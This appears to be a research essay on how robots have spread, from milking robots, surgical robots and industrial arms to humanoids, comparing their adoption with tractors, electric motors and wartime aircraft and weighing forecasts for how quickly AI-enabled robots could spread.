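Dutch farms installed the first commercial milking robots in 1992. Farmers bought them despite the price, which was about $200,000 in 2005, a thousand times that of a Roomba.

A cow walks into a milking robot's stall when she likes, because there is feed in it. The robot reads her electronic tag, and if she was milked too recently, it opens the gate and lets her out. Otherwise, an arm cleans her teats, finds them with a laser or camera, and attaches four cups. If she kicks a cup off, the arm tries again. If it keeps failing, the robot lets her out and alerts the farmer.

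One stall can serve about 60 cows. Milking them 2.5 times a day at seven minutes each takes 17.5 hours, which leaves time for cleaning and for cows that take longer. If the robot saves four hours of work a day at $20 an hour, it saves about $29,000 a year and pays for itself in just under seven years, not counting maintenance. That is slow by factory standards, but many family farmers will pay a good deal to avoid having to milk cows every day of the year, often before dawn.

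Farmers also adapt the farm to the robot. They lay out the barn so that cows pass the stall, fetch the ones that do not come, and avoid keeping cows whose udders the arm cannot handle. The cow can still move during milking, but the stall limits where she can stand, much as a fixture keeps a steel panel in position.

UNECE's figures imply about 2,200 "field robots", a class that included milking and forestry machines, at the end of 2004. The federation's figures imply about 14,500 four years later, mainly for milking. Better reporting probably explains part of this increase, because UNECE had warned that many companies gave it no data. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that there were more than 35,000 milking robots worldwide in 2017. Sales of agricultural robots fell by 6% in 2024, mainly because farmers bought fewer machines for milking and for growing crops, according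 to Business Wire's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom, IFR Reports* (2025). Very large dairies often prefer a conventional milking parlour, where a few hired workers can milk hundreds of cows an hour.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots spread because surgeons still make the decisions. Surgery otherwise seems a poor candidate for robots, since patients are soft and vary a great deal, and a failed operation cannot simply be repeated later.

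The best-known surgical robot is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical and approved in the United States in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls. Instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale and without hand tremor. Most surgical robots don't meet the ISO definition of a robot, because a person steers them, but the International Federation of Robotics counts them anyway.

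Intuitive reported about 9,900 da Vinci systems in hospitals at the end of 2024, up 14% a year from about 1,400 at the end of 2009. Surgeons used them for nearly 2.7 million operations in 2024, a little more than one per machine per working day.

Better results for patients do not fully explain why hospitals buy surgical robots. The ROLARR trial randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8% of the robotic operations and 12% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The robots make keyhole surgery easier on the surgeon, and hospitals use them to attract patients and staff. Their sales are therefore good evidence that hospitals will pay for precise remote control, but they provide almost no evidence about machines that act on their own.

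### Why homes, shops and care were harder

Each of the three machines does one narrow job, and a person deals with whatever it cannot handle. A failure by the vacuum or the milking robot does little harm, and both push only gently. A failure during surgery could seriously harm the patient, so a person controls every movement of the surgical robot.

A rough way to compare such jobs is to count the staff or household time that a robot saves per use:

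net saving = s − f − p × r

Here s is the time the job takes by hand, f is the time a person spends preparing and supervising the robot, p is the chance that the robot fails, and r is the time needed to fix a failure. Suppose vacuuming takes 15 minutes by hand. If the owner spends one minute clearing the floor, and the robot gets stuck one time in ten and then needs two minutes of help, it saves 13.8 minutes on average.

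Suppose two care workers can move a resident from bed to chair in three minutes, which takes six minutes of staff time. With a lifting robot, one worker can do it alone but needs two minutes to fetch the machine and five to position the resident and operate it. The robot adds a minute of staff time per lift even if it never fails, and a failure could break the resident's hip. The anthropologist James Wright observed a Japanese care home where staff gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long.

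The federation recorded sales of 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024, of which only 536 were for care at home. It attributes the low number to less structured surroundings and stricter demands for safety and reliability.

Pepper, a talking robot on wheels that the Japanese company SoftBank sold to homes, shops and care homes from 2015, was safe enough but had no clear job. A shop could use it to greet customers, but they soon lost interest, and staff still had to answer their questions. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production the year before, after making about 27,000.

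Companies may also abandon robots that do narrow, forgiving tasks. Walmart put robots that scanned shelves for missing goods in about 500 stores. The robots touched nothing, and a missed gap on a shelf did little harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart dropped them in 2020 after finding simpler methods that worked about as well. By then, many more workers were walking the aisles to collect online orders, and they could spot the gaps as they went.

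Restaurant robots that carry trays have done better, but the waiter still has to load the tray and often serve the food, so the robot saves only the walking. IDTechEx's *Service Robots 2026-2036* says high upfront costs deter the small restaurants that make up most of the industry. Müller listed restaurant delivery among the markets that had yet to reach scale in 2025. The 11% fall in hospitality robot sales in 2024 excludes tray carriers, which the federation counts under transport.

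### The forecasts of 2005

In October 2005, UNECE forecast service robot sales from 2005 to 2008. Subtracting its totals for the end of 2004 from those the federation published in 2009 gives the actual sales.

| Sold in 2005–2008 | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional robots | 50,000 | 38,000 | 32% too high |
| Domestic robots | 4.5 million | 3.2 million | 41% too high |
| Entertainment robots | 2.5 million | 1.9 million | 32% too high |

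The same release forecast the 2008 stock of industrial robots to within 1%. The financial crisis explains little of the difference, because it came only at the end of the period and sales of robot vacuums still rose by almost 50% in 2008. That rise implies sales of about 630,000 in 2007, so the market had grown little since 2004, when 550,000 domestic robots were sold.

UNECE was also wrong about which professional robots would sell. The next table gives approximate cumulative totals, most of them calculated from published percentages.

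| Type of robot | End of 2004 | End of 2008 | Named as a growth area in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, rescue and security | 1,250 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Field, mainly milking | 2,200 | 14,500 | No |
| Logistics | 270 | 3,200 | No |
| Cleaning | 3,500 | 5,700 | Yes |
| Medical | 2,750 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Underwater | 5,300 | 5,000 | Yes |

Cumulative sales cannot fall, so the federation must have revised its count of underwater robots or lost some suppliers from its sample. Either way, suppliers can't have sold many. Defence robots made up about half of all professional sales over the four years, when armies in Iraq and Afghanistan needed bomb-disposal machines. Without those sales, the forecast would have been much further off. Logistics, which UNECE left off its list, is now the largest professional use by far.

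Humanoid robots were at the top of UNECE's list. By 2009 the federation had dropped them from its list of growth areas and added field and logistics robots.

### The first count of humanoids

The federation published its first count of humanoids in September 2026. Companies sold about 7,000 in 2025, roughly one for every 86 industrial robots. The count covers only robots that look like a person and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though they don't need legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). It leaves out consumer and military models and robots under 140 cm, including popular ones such as Unitree's G1, which is about 130 cm tall.

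Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to generate data for training AI models. The federation says most current uses are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, which is hard to reconcile with its own requirement of autonomy. It also sees no strong business case yet, particularly in industry.

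Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, an average growth rate of 91% a year. The 2026 forecast is 13 times the federation's count for 2025, although the bank may be using a wider definition.

Carmakers are among the main early customers, but Bieller said their pilots involve only single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots. If 50 car plants had 20 humanoids each, which is probably an overestimate, they would account for 1,000 of the 7,000.

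## How robot diffusion compares with that of other major technologies

The number of robots working in factories took 64 years to reach five million. Whether that is slow for a major technology depends on how we measure speed, because the usual measures can produce very different results for the same machine.

One way to compare technologies is to count the years from the first sale until 10% of eventual users have the technology, and then the years from 10% to 90%. The first period shows how long the technology took to become useful and affordable, and the second shows how quickly it spread after that. If adoption follows a logistic curve with speed r, the second period lasts 4.4/r years, or 22 years when r = 0.2.

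Another measure is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. A third is intensity of use, such as robots per worker. The last two need to be measured separately. Mexican factories, for example, were already buying robots in 2004 but still have only about a fifth as many per worker as American factories.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo define a country's usage lag as the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as that country does now. If American robot density grew steadily between the published figures for 2004 and 2021, China was 14 or 15 years behind the United States in 2020 and about eight years behind in 2025.

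### Why the ceiling matters so much for robots

The time a technology takes to reach 10% or 90% of its eventual users depends on their total number, which is hard to estimate from early data. Grubler's *Time for a Change* (1997) gives the example of the Cistercian order, which grew to some 740 monasteries, about 80% of them founded in its first hundred years. No one could have calculated that percentage in 1120, because the eventual total was not yet known.

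Robots are still spreading, so any estimate of the density they will eventually reach is a guess. The world had 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, which, given the number of robots in use, implies about 330 million employees. The next table shows scenarios in which the whole world eventually reaches either a density that one country or industry already has or one robot per worker.

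| Eventual robots per 10,000 employees | Eventual stock | Share reached by 2025 | Year the stock passed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 469, as in Germany | 15.5 million | 32% | About 2014 |
| 1,066, as in South Korea | 35 million | 14% | 2021 |
| 1,457, as in American car making in 2021 | 48 million | 10% | 2025 |
| 10,000, one per worker | 330 million | 1.5% | Not yet |

If robot use eventually levels off at Germany's level, robots took 53 years to reach 10% of that level and are now in the steep part of the adoption curve. If there will eventually be a robot for every worker, their spread has hardly begun.

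Counting factories instead of robots gives a different result. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American plants with robots passed 10% around 2019, 58 years after General Motors installed the first one. This measure treats every plant as a potential user. If half of them will never have work for a robot, 10% of potential users is only 5% of all plants, a level reached earlier.

### Large firms in Japan and the United States

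The economist Edwin Mansfield found a much faster spread by counting only large firms. His *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988) used random samples of 100 major American firms in ten industries and 75 Japanese firms in four. In the average American industry, it took about 12 years after the first firm began using robots for half of the major potential users to do so, compared with about eight years in Japan.

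Mansfield called the spread of robots in America slow compared with that of other major industrial innovations. His 1961 study covered twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average for half of the firms in that study to begin using an innovation. Numerically controlled machine tools took about five years to reach half of firms. Robots therefore spread at a normal speed among large Japanese firms and somewhat slowly among American ones.

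Mansfield's model treats adoption as imitation. As more firms use a machine, the others learn that it works and face competitors with lower costs. The machine spreads faster if it is more profitable, and more slowly if it is a large investment for the firms adopting it. Economists had already applied the model to dozens of innovations when *Robots and the Imitation Process* (Mansfield, 1990) applied it to robots. It fitted reasonably well in both Japan and the United States. In the model, Japan's later start explains all of its faster imitation, because Japanese firms could learn from experience elsewhere.

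In 1985 the Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as the American ones, depending on the industry. A later start does not explain how many robots each firm bought, and Mansfield attributed much of the gap to the return that firms required. Japanese firms often accepted 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. A $100,000 robot cell that returns $25,000 a year would meet the Japanese requirement but not the American one. Mansfield estimated that Japanese firms would have used at least 50% fewer robots if they had applied American standards.

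The two samples cover different industries, so the gap between eight and 12 years is approximate. The difference from the survey of American plants of all sizes is much larger.

### Numerically controlled machine tools

Numerically controlled machine tools also reached large firms quickly, yet they made up only 3% to 4% of American metal-cutting machine tools after 25 years. Most adopters had evidently bought a few and kept their old machines. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies did not spread along a logistic curve when measured by intensity of use rather than by the number of adopters.

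Hunt and Hunt gave three reasons for the slow growth. Numerical control had no advantage over ordinary machine tools unless a part needed great precision or a shop made it in moderate-sized batches. It also required programming, which was a new skill for machine shops. Finally, the hardware cost $150,000 to $200,000, which many small firms could not afford. A 1978 survey covered firms with 50 to 100 employees that seemed likely candidates for numerical control but did not use it. More than 72% of them had never evaluated it.

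All three reasons also apply to robots. Demand was similarly unsteady, and American shipments fell from 3,000 machines in 1967 to 1,200 in 1971. But cheap microprocessors later made computer control normal on new production machine tools, so a ceiling based on the uses that were profitable in 1981 would have been far too low.

### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft, and all the shafting turned even when only one machine was in use.

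Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied just over half by 1919 and almost 80% by 1929.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electric motors were slow to raise factory productivity. Many owners first put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant redesigning the factory, and owners with sound old buildings had little reason to do so. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, after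 companies had built many new plants.

In *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, Ayres (1987) says that individual electric motors played a major part in speeding up American productivity growth, and that electrification made plant layout more flexible.

Robots have also done best where companies designed the workplace around them, as in Amazon's warehouses and new car plants. But a motor could drive almost any machine once an electrician had connected it, whereas a robot usually needs new fixtures and programming for each product. David's account shows that a very useful technology can spread slowly at first, but it is not evidence that a slow-spreading technology is about to speed up.

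### Tractors, quality and wages

American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920, 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960. The number grew 7.6% a year over those 40 years, a little slower than the world's robot stock has grown since 2004.

Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that the tractor's slow spread could be explained without obstacles such as lack of information or credit, though economists had often taken it as a sign of them. Their model reproduced the slow spread even though its farmers always chose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour.

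One reason in the model is that tractors kept improving. Early ones were heavy and suited mainly to ploughing, while later ones could also work between rows of growing crops. The more important reason is farm wages, which rose little before 1940 and then climbed steeply. Suppose a tractor saves 600 hours of work a year but costs $150 a year more than a team of horses. If the wage is 20 cents an hour, the tractor saves only $120 in wages and the farmer keeps the horses, but at 50 cents it saves $300 and the farmer buys it.

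The model's good fit shows that slow adoption can be a sensible response to prices, though it does not rule out other obstacles, such as scarce credit during the Depression. The same reasoning fits China, where factories bought few robots while labour was very cheap.

The upper limit on tractor adoption was easier to estimate than the limit on robot adoption is. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, and tractors could eventually do nearly all of their pulling. Nobody has a comparable count of the factory tasks that robots could take over.

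The next table puts these machines side by side. The order changes with the measure.

| Technology in the United States | Level of use | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerically controlled machine tools | Half of major firms in an industry | 5, from the industry's first use |
| Robots | Half of major firms in an industry | 12, from the industry's first use |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 3–4% of metal-cutting machine tools | 25 |
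| Electric motors | Half of mechanical power in factories | 37, from Edison's power station |
| Tractors | 23% of farms | 48, from the first tractor in 1892 |
| Robots | 10% of manufacturing plants | 58 |

### Aircraft in the Second World War

Factories can increase output of a complex machine much faster than these examples suggest. The United States built roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled each year on average.

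The government made this possible by removing the usual risks. It ordered the aircraft in advance, paid for most of the new factories, and stopped civilian car production, which freed workers and machinery. It also trained pilots and built airfields, so finished aircraft did not sit unused for lack of either.

Manufacturers also became more efficient with practice. The engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, if the first aircraft of a type took 100,000 hours, the thousandth would take about 11,000. Even so, Ford's huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took about three years from the start of construction to reach its target of one bomber an hour.

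If robot output doubled every year for four years, it would rise from 603,000 to 9.6 million robots a year. At $100,000 per complete cell, that many would cost nearly $1 trillion a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. The world could afford it, but no single buyer has a reason to order so many. Private companies would have to find profitable work for each robot, and integrators would have to install it. The wartime record therefore shows how fast manufacturing can grow when demand is guaranteed, but it is weak evidence of how fast ordinary customers adopt a machine.

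### Are robots a general-purpose technology?

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Electricity and computers are the usual examples. *The diffusion of industrial robots*, a chapter in a handbook on smart technologies, concludes that robots are "still far from being a general-purpose technology", because few robots work outside manufacturing or in small firms.

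The main counterargument is that robot use is becoming less concentrated in a few industries, as the falling share of robots used to make cars and electronics shows. Robots have also improved over time and encouraged inventions such as better grippers and vision systems, so they partly meet the other two conditions.

Most general-purpose technologies begin with a few uses, so early concentration would not rule robots out as one. But robthe use of robots has stayed concentrated for longer than the use of electricity did. Within 47 years of the opening of Edison's power station, electric motors supplied most of the power in American factories, and homes, shops and trams also used electricity. Two industries still buy almost half of all industrial robots, 64 years after the first one was installed.

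How robots compare with other major technologies depends on which machines are included. Computer-controlled machinery as a whole, including machine tools, warehouse vehicles and robots, is much more comparable to electricity than robot arms alone are. Numerically controlled machine tools are a closer comparison for the arms.

### Shorter lags, and the difference software makes

New technologies now reach most countries sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average, and newer ones sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an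 average lag of 41 years.

These studies estimate when a technology arrived in each country from the shape of that country's curve. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then gradually slows, so a steeper curve suggests a more recent arrival. The next table gives some of the averages from Fink and colleagues.

| Technology | Assumed year of invention | Average adoption lag |
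|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The full results give an average lag of about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and about 17 years for later ones. This difference probably exaggerates how much lags have shortened. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country in them could have a lag of more than 14 years, and late adopters may be missing. The year of invention is also debatable. Electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would add about 80 years to their lag.

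The data on personal computers are better evidence of faster adoption because they cover more countries and several decades. But solar power and electric cars, which require a lot of new equipment, took much longer to spread than the digital technologies. The sample does not include robots, which have more in common with solar power and electric cars.

Technologies that reach poor countries sooner are not always used as much there as in rich countries. Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. Mobile networks are an exception. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use 4G 135% as intensively as rich countries do, compared with only 24% for cars.

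Chatbots have spread even faster because most of their users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025, more than 700 million people, about a tenth of the world's adults, used it every week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists. Chatbots need expensive data centres, but the supplier pays for these and many users share them. A new user can try a chatbot in a minute, often for free.

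A weekly user may ask only one question a week, so this figure measures how widely people use chatbots but not how much work they do with them. Business use has grown more slowly. In mid-2025 about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI, including older kinds, to produce goods or services. That is still well above the 2% of firms that used robots between 2016 and 2018.

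Robots cannot spread in this way, because someone has to build, install and eventually replace each one. One robot for every ten manufacturing workers would mean 33 million worldwide. If robots last 12 years, keeping that many in use would take 2.75 million new ones a year, about four and a half times as many as factories installed in 2025.

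## Whether this history can predict the spread of AI-enabled robots

If the world's robot stock keeps growing at 8.8% a year, its average since 2004, it will grow from five million to 100 million in about 35 years. At the rate China's stock grew over two decades, that would take less than 11 years. Both rates come from the history of industrial robots, so a forecast for AI-enabled robots depends heavily on which part of that history it uses.

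### Reference classes and their growth rates

A stock that grows at an annual rate of g takes ln 20 / ln(1 + g) years to grow twentyfold. The next table gives this time for eight reference classes.

| Reference class | What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time | From 5 million to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots outside China, 2004–2024 | Stock | 5.9% | 12 years | 52 years |
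| All industrial robots, 2004–2025 | Stock | 8.8% | 8 years | 35 years |
| Amazon's fleet, mid-2022 to mid-2025 | Fleet | 24% | 3.2 years | 14 years |
| Collaborative robots, 2017–2024 | Yearly installations | 28% | 2.8 years | 12 years |
| Industrial robots in China, 2004–2024 | Stock | 33% | 2.5 years | under 11 years |
| Industrial robots in seven countries, 1974–1984 | Stock | 44% | 1.9 years | 8 years |
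| Amazon's fleet, end of 2014 to mid-2025 | Fleet | 49% | 1.7 years | 7.5 years |
| American military aircraft, 1940–1944 | Yearly output | 100% | 1 year | 4.3 years |

The growth rates for collaborative robots and aircraft describe yearly output, and the total number in use grows more slowly at first. The number of robots in use would pass 100 million after a little over six years if installations doubled every year from 2025, or after almost 15 years if they grew by 28% a year.

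A stock of 100 million would also require far more new robots each year than the 603,000 that factories installed in 2025. Under the 12-year rule, factories would be installing about 13 million a year when the stock reached 100 million if it had grown at 8.8%, and about 26 million a year if it had grown at China's rate.

The formula also has no upper limit. With today's manufacturing workforce, 100 million robots would be about 3,000 per 10,000 employees, slightly more than South Korean car plants had in 2021. Either factories worldwide would have to become that automated, or robots would have to do a lot of work outside factories.

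The fast rates in the table come from cases that started small and that we already know succeeded. The worldwide rate of 8.8% also includes countries where robots hardly spread and companies that gave up on them, so it is the better starting point for predicting the growth of the robot industry as a whole. A new kind of robot that starts from a few thousand units is more like the fast cases, but most new kinds never grow like Amazon's fleet.

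### What AI could change: the ceiling and the speed

On the logistic diffusion curve, AI could raise the ceiling K, the speed r, or both. The ceiling rises if robots can do tasks they could not do before, such as sewing or picking mixed parts from a bin. The speed rises if integration gets cheaper. An integrator has to design each new cell, but a company can copy software trained on one robot to all its other robots of the same type.

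The next table starts from five million robots at the end of 2025. A ceiling of 35 million is roughly how many robots there would be if every country had South Korea's robot density, and a ceiling of 350 million is slightly more than one robot per manufacturing worker.

| Ceiling K | Speed r | Robots in 2035 | Robots in 2045 | Robots in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.1 | 11 million | 19 million | 27 million |
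| 350 million | 0.1 | 13 million | 34 million | 79 million |
| 35 million | 0.2 | 19 million | 32 million | 34 million |
| 350 million | 0.2 | 34 million | 155 million | 299 million |

Over the first ten years, doubling the speed of adoption adds far more robots than raising the ceiling on their number tenfold. By 2055 the ceiling matters more. A forecast for the next decade should therefore depend mainly on how quickly and cheaply companies can put a robot to work, and less on how many tasks robots could do in principle. Cheaper integration also raises the ceiling, because it makes robots profitable for small batches.

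AI may do little about some other limits, such as the time it takes to build robot factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant could take six to ten months.

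Replacement cycles also slow adoption. If factories replace a production line only when it wears out after 12 years, they replace about 8% of lines each year. Even a perfect robot would then take six years to reach half of them, unless it saved enough money to justify scrapping lines that still work.

Safety approval could be harder for some AI-enabled robots than for ordinary arms. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that cutting power to a robot that balances on two legs can make it fall on someone. The effect on site changes is the least certain. A robot that needed no fixtures would avoid many of these changes, but the owner might still have to rearrange the line, retrain staff and find work for the robot between batches.

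The number of AI-enabled robots could grow quickly even if the total number of robots did not, because new arms can come with learned control instead of conventional control. If installations keep growing by 8% a year and the share with learned control rises evenly from almost nothing to half by 2035, factories would have about 2.9 million AI-enabled arms by then. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are counting all robots that use AI or only the additional robots that factories buy because of AI.

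### The case for trusting the record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". AI can spread only as fast as new capabilities become products, people learn to use those products, and organizations change how they work.

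Narayanan and Kapoor's most important premise is that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system cannot remove them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also distinguishes deployment, which makes a technology available, from diffusion, which is its spread into use. For example, almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

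The history of industrial robots can be used to test the premise that limits outside the technology slow its spread, and much of that history fits. General Motors had trouble with its robots in the 1980s, and robot use grew quickly in new factories and warehouses, where nobody had to reorganize an existing operation.

But the robot's own shortcomings caused some of the limits that seem external to it. A robot that could find parts and detect people would need fewer fixtures and fences, which would remove part of the cost of integration even if organizations still changed slowly. The history therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on reorganization, but we cannot use it to estimate how much of the delay would remain with more capable robots.

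They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, but in 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to this. That judgement now looks outdated, because researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The history of industrial robots cannot be used to test what happens to hardware when AI does the engineering.

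Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and Rethink Robotics, bases his case on how long past technologies took to deploy. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up and that hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as container shipping, took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

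His main example is the driverless car, which is an AI-enabled robot. He saw a talk about one that drove on a German motorway in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis in 2012. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small number compared with the city's other cars. People at a remote centre help the cars when they get stuck.

Brooks also gives a good counterexample. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of about 37% a year. He admits this surprised him. Like Amazon, SpaceX was its own largest customer, and about half of the launches carried its own satellites or other payloads. Complex hardware can evidently spread quickly when the company that makes it also decides how much to buy.

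His argument about the most extreme forecasts is stronger. One humanoid company's chief executive predicted that its robots would be in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière think world production could clearly reach only 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, even if demand jumped hugely at the end of 2027.

### The case for much faster growth

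Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organization Coefficient Giving, assumes instead that AI will become able to do all the cognitive work people do. He argues that such a system could also operate robots, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. The economy could then add workers by manufacturing robots.

To estimate how fast a stock of factories and robots would grow, Binder used American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each owns. Suppose $100 million of factories and robots can produce another $100 million worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles in a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months. Today's economy cannot grow this way because there would be no one to run the new factories.

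Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. At first, overall production would take several years to double, but robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar similarly argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), also depends on superhuman AI. It predicts that the impact of such AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

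The record of existing robots partly supports Binder's premise that hardware is not the obstacle. Factory arms and surgical robots show that a machine under skilled control can do a great deal, but the evidence on hands and durability is weaker. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that a humanoid whose elbow motor fails every week would not be worth buying, however good its software. Industrial arms last for years, but humanoids have not yet worked long enough for anyone to know whether they will too.

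Binder's cost estimate also leaves out much of what factories have paid for, such as integration. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If integration added $60,000 and the robot worked 4,000 hours a year, it would take nine months. That would still be an excellent investment, so his conclusion holds as long as the robot can do the job.

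In reply to arguments like Narayanan and Kapoor's, he says that slow diffusion can only delay the explosion. He calls a few more years "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The history of industrial robots does not support such a short delay for existing companies. Robots took about 12 years to reach half of the large firms in an average American industry, and 58 years to reach 10% of manufacturing plants.

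Binder could answer that new companies can build automated factories, so existing ones need not adopt anything. This is his best reply, and the growth of robots in China and at Amazon gives it some support. In both cases, though, people still designed the buildings, maintained the machines and did the work that robots could not do.

Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI could sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Yet Lee expects it to take only 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. Even starting from 10,000 robots, reaching 100 million in 20 years requires growth of 58% a year, faster than Amazon's long-run rate. Lee therefore disagrees with Cotra mostly about when a cheap, durable and capable robot will exist. He also warns that he once thought sidewalk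 delivery robots were about to be everywhere, but six years later they were still uncommon, although their maker had grown a lot and the robots needed no major breakthrough.

Wartime production offers some evidence of how much sudden demand can speed up growth in output. Denain and Rivière compared growth before and after several such shocks. American fighter aircraft output went from growing by 25% a year to nearly tripling each year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the factor by which output grew each year became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Robot arm output has been growing by about 9% a year, so the same change would raise its growth to roughly 50% to 140% a year. The range leaves out their slowest case, small military drones, and their fastest, synthetic rubber.

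At these rates, manufacturers would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lowered their estimate to a plausible 5 to 10 million after considering how long factories and precision gears would take to scale up. This is an estimate of how many humanoids could be supplied if robots could do most manual work, and it doesn't include the probability that such robots will exist.

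### AI-enabled robots in paid work by late 2026

Humanoid shipments are growing much faster than industrial robot sales ever did over a comparable period. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported that another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reported that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, an increase of 432%. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

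Most of these robots do not do factory or warehouse work. The shares in the next table are Counterpoint's, from 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. The numbers are those shares multiplied by Counterpoint's total of 22,000.

| Use of humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, education, research and data collection | over 60% | over 13,000 |
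| Guiding visitors and shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The relevant measure of demand for robot labour is the roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses. A humanoid that dances at a trade fair may earn money for its owner, but it provides almost no evidence of that demand, and sales to researchers and data-collection centres are investments in future robots. Shipments to factories and warehouses grew even faster than the overall market.

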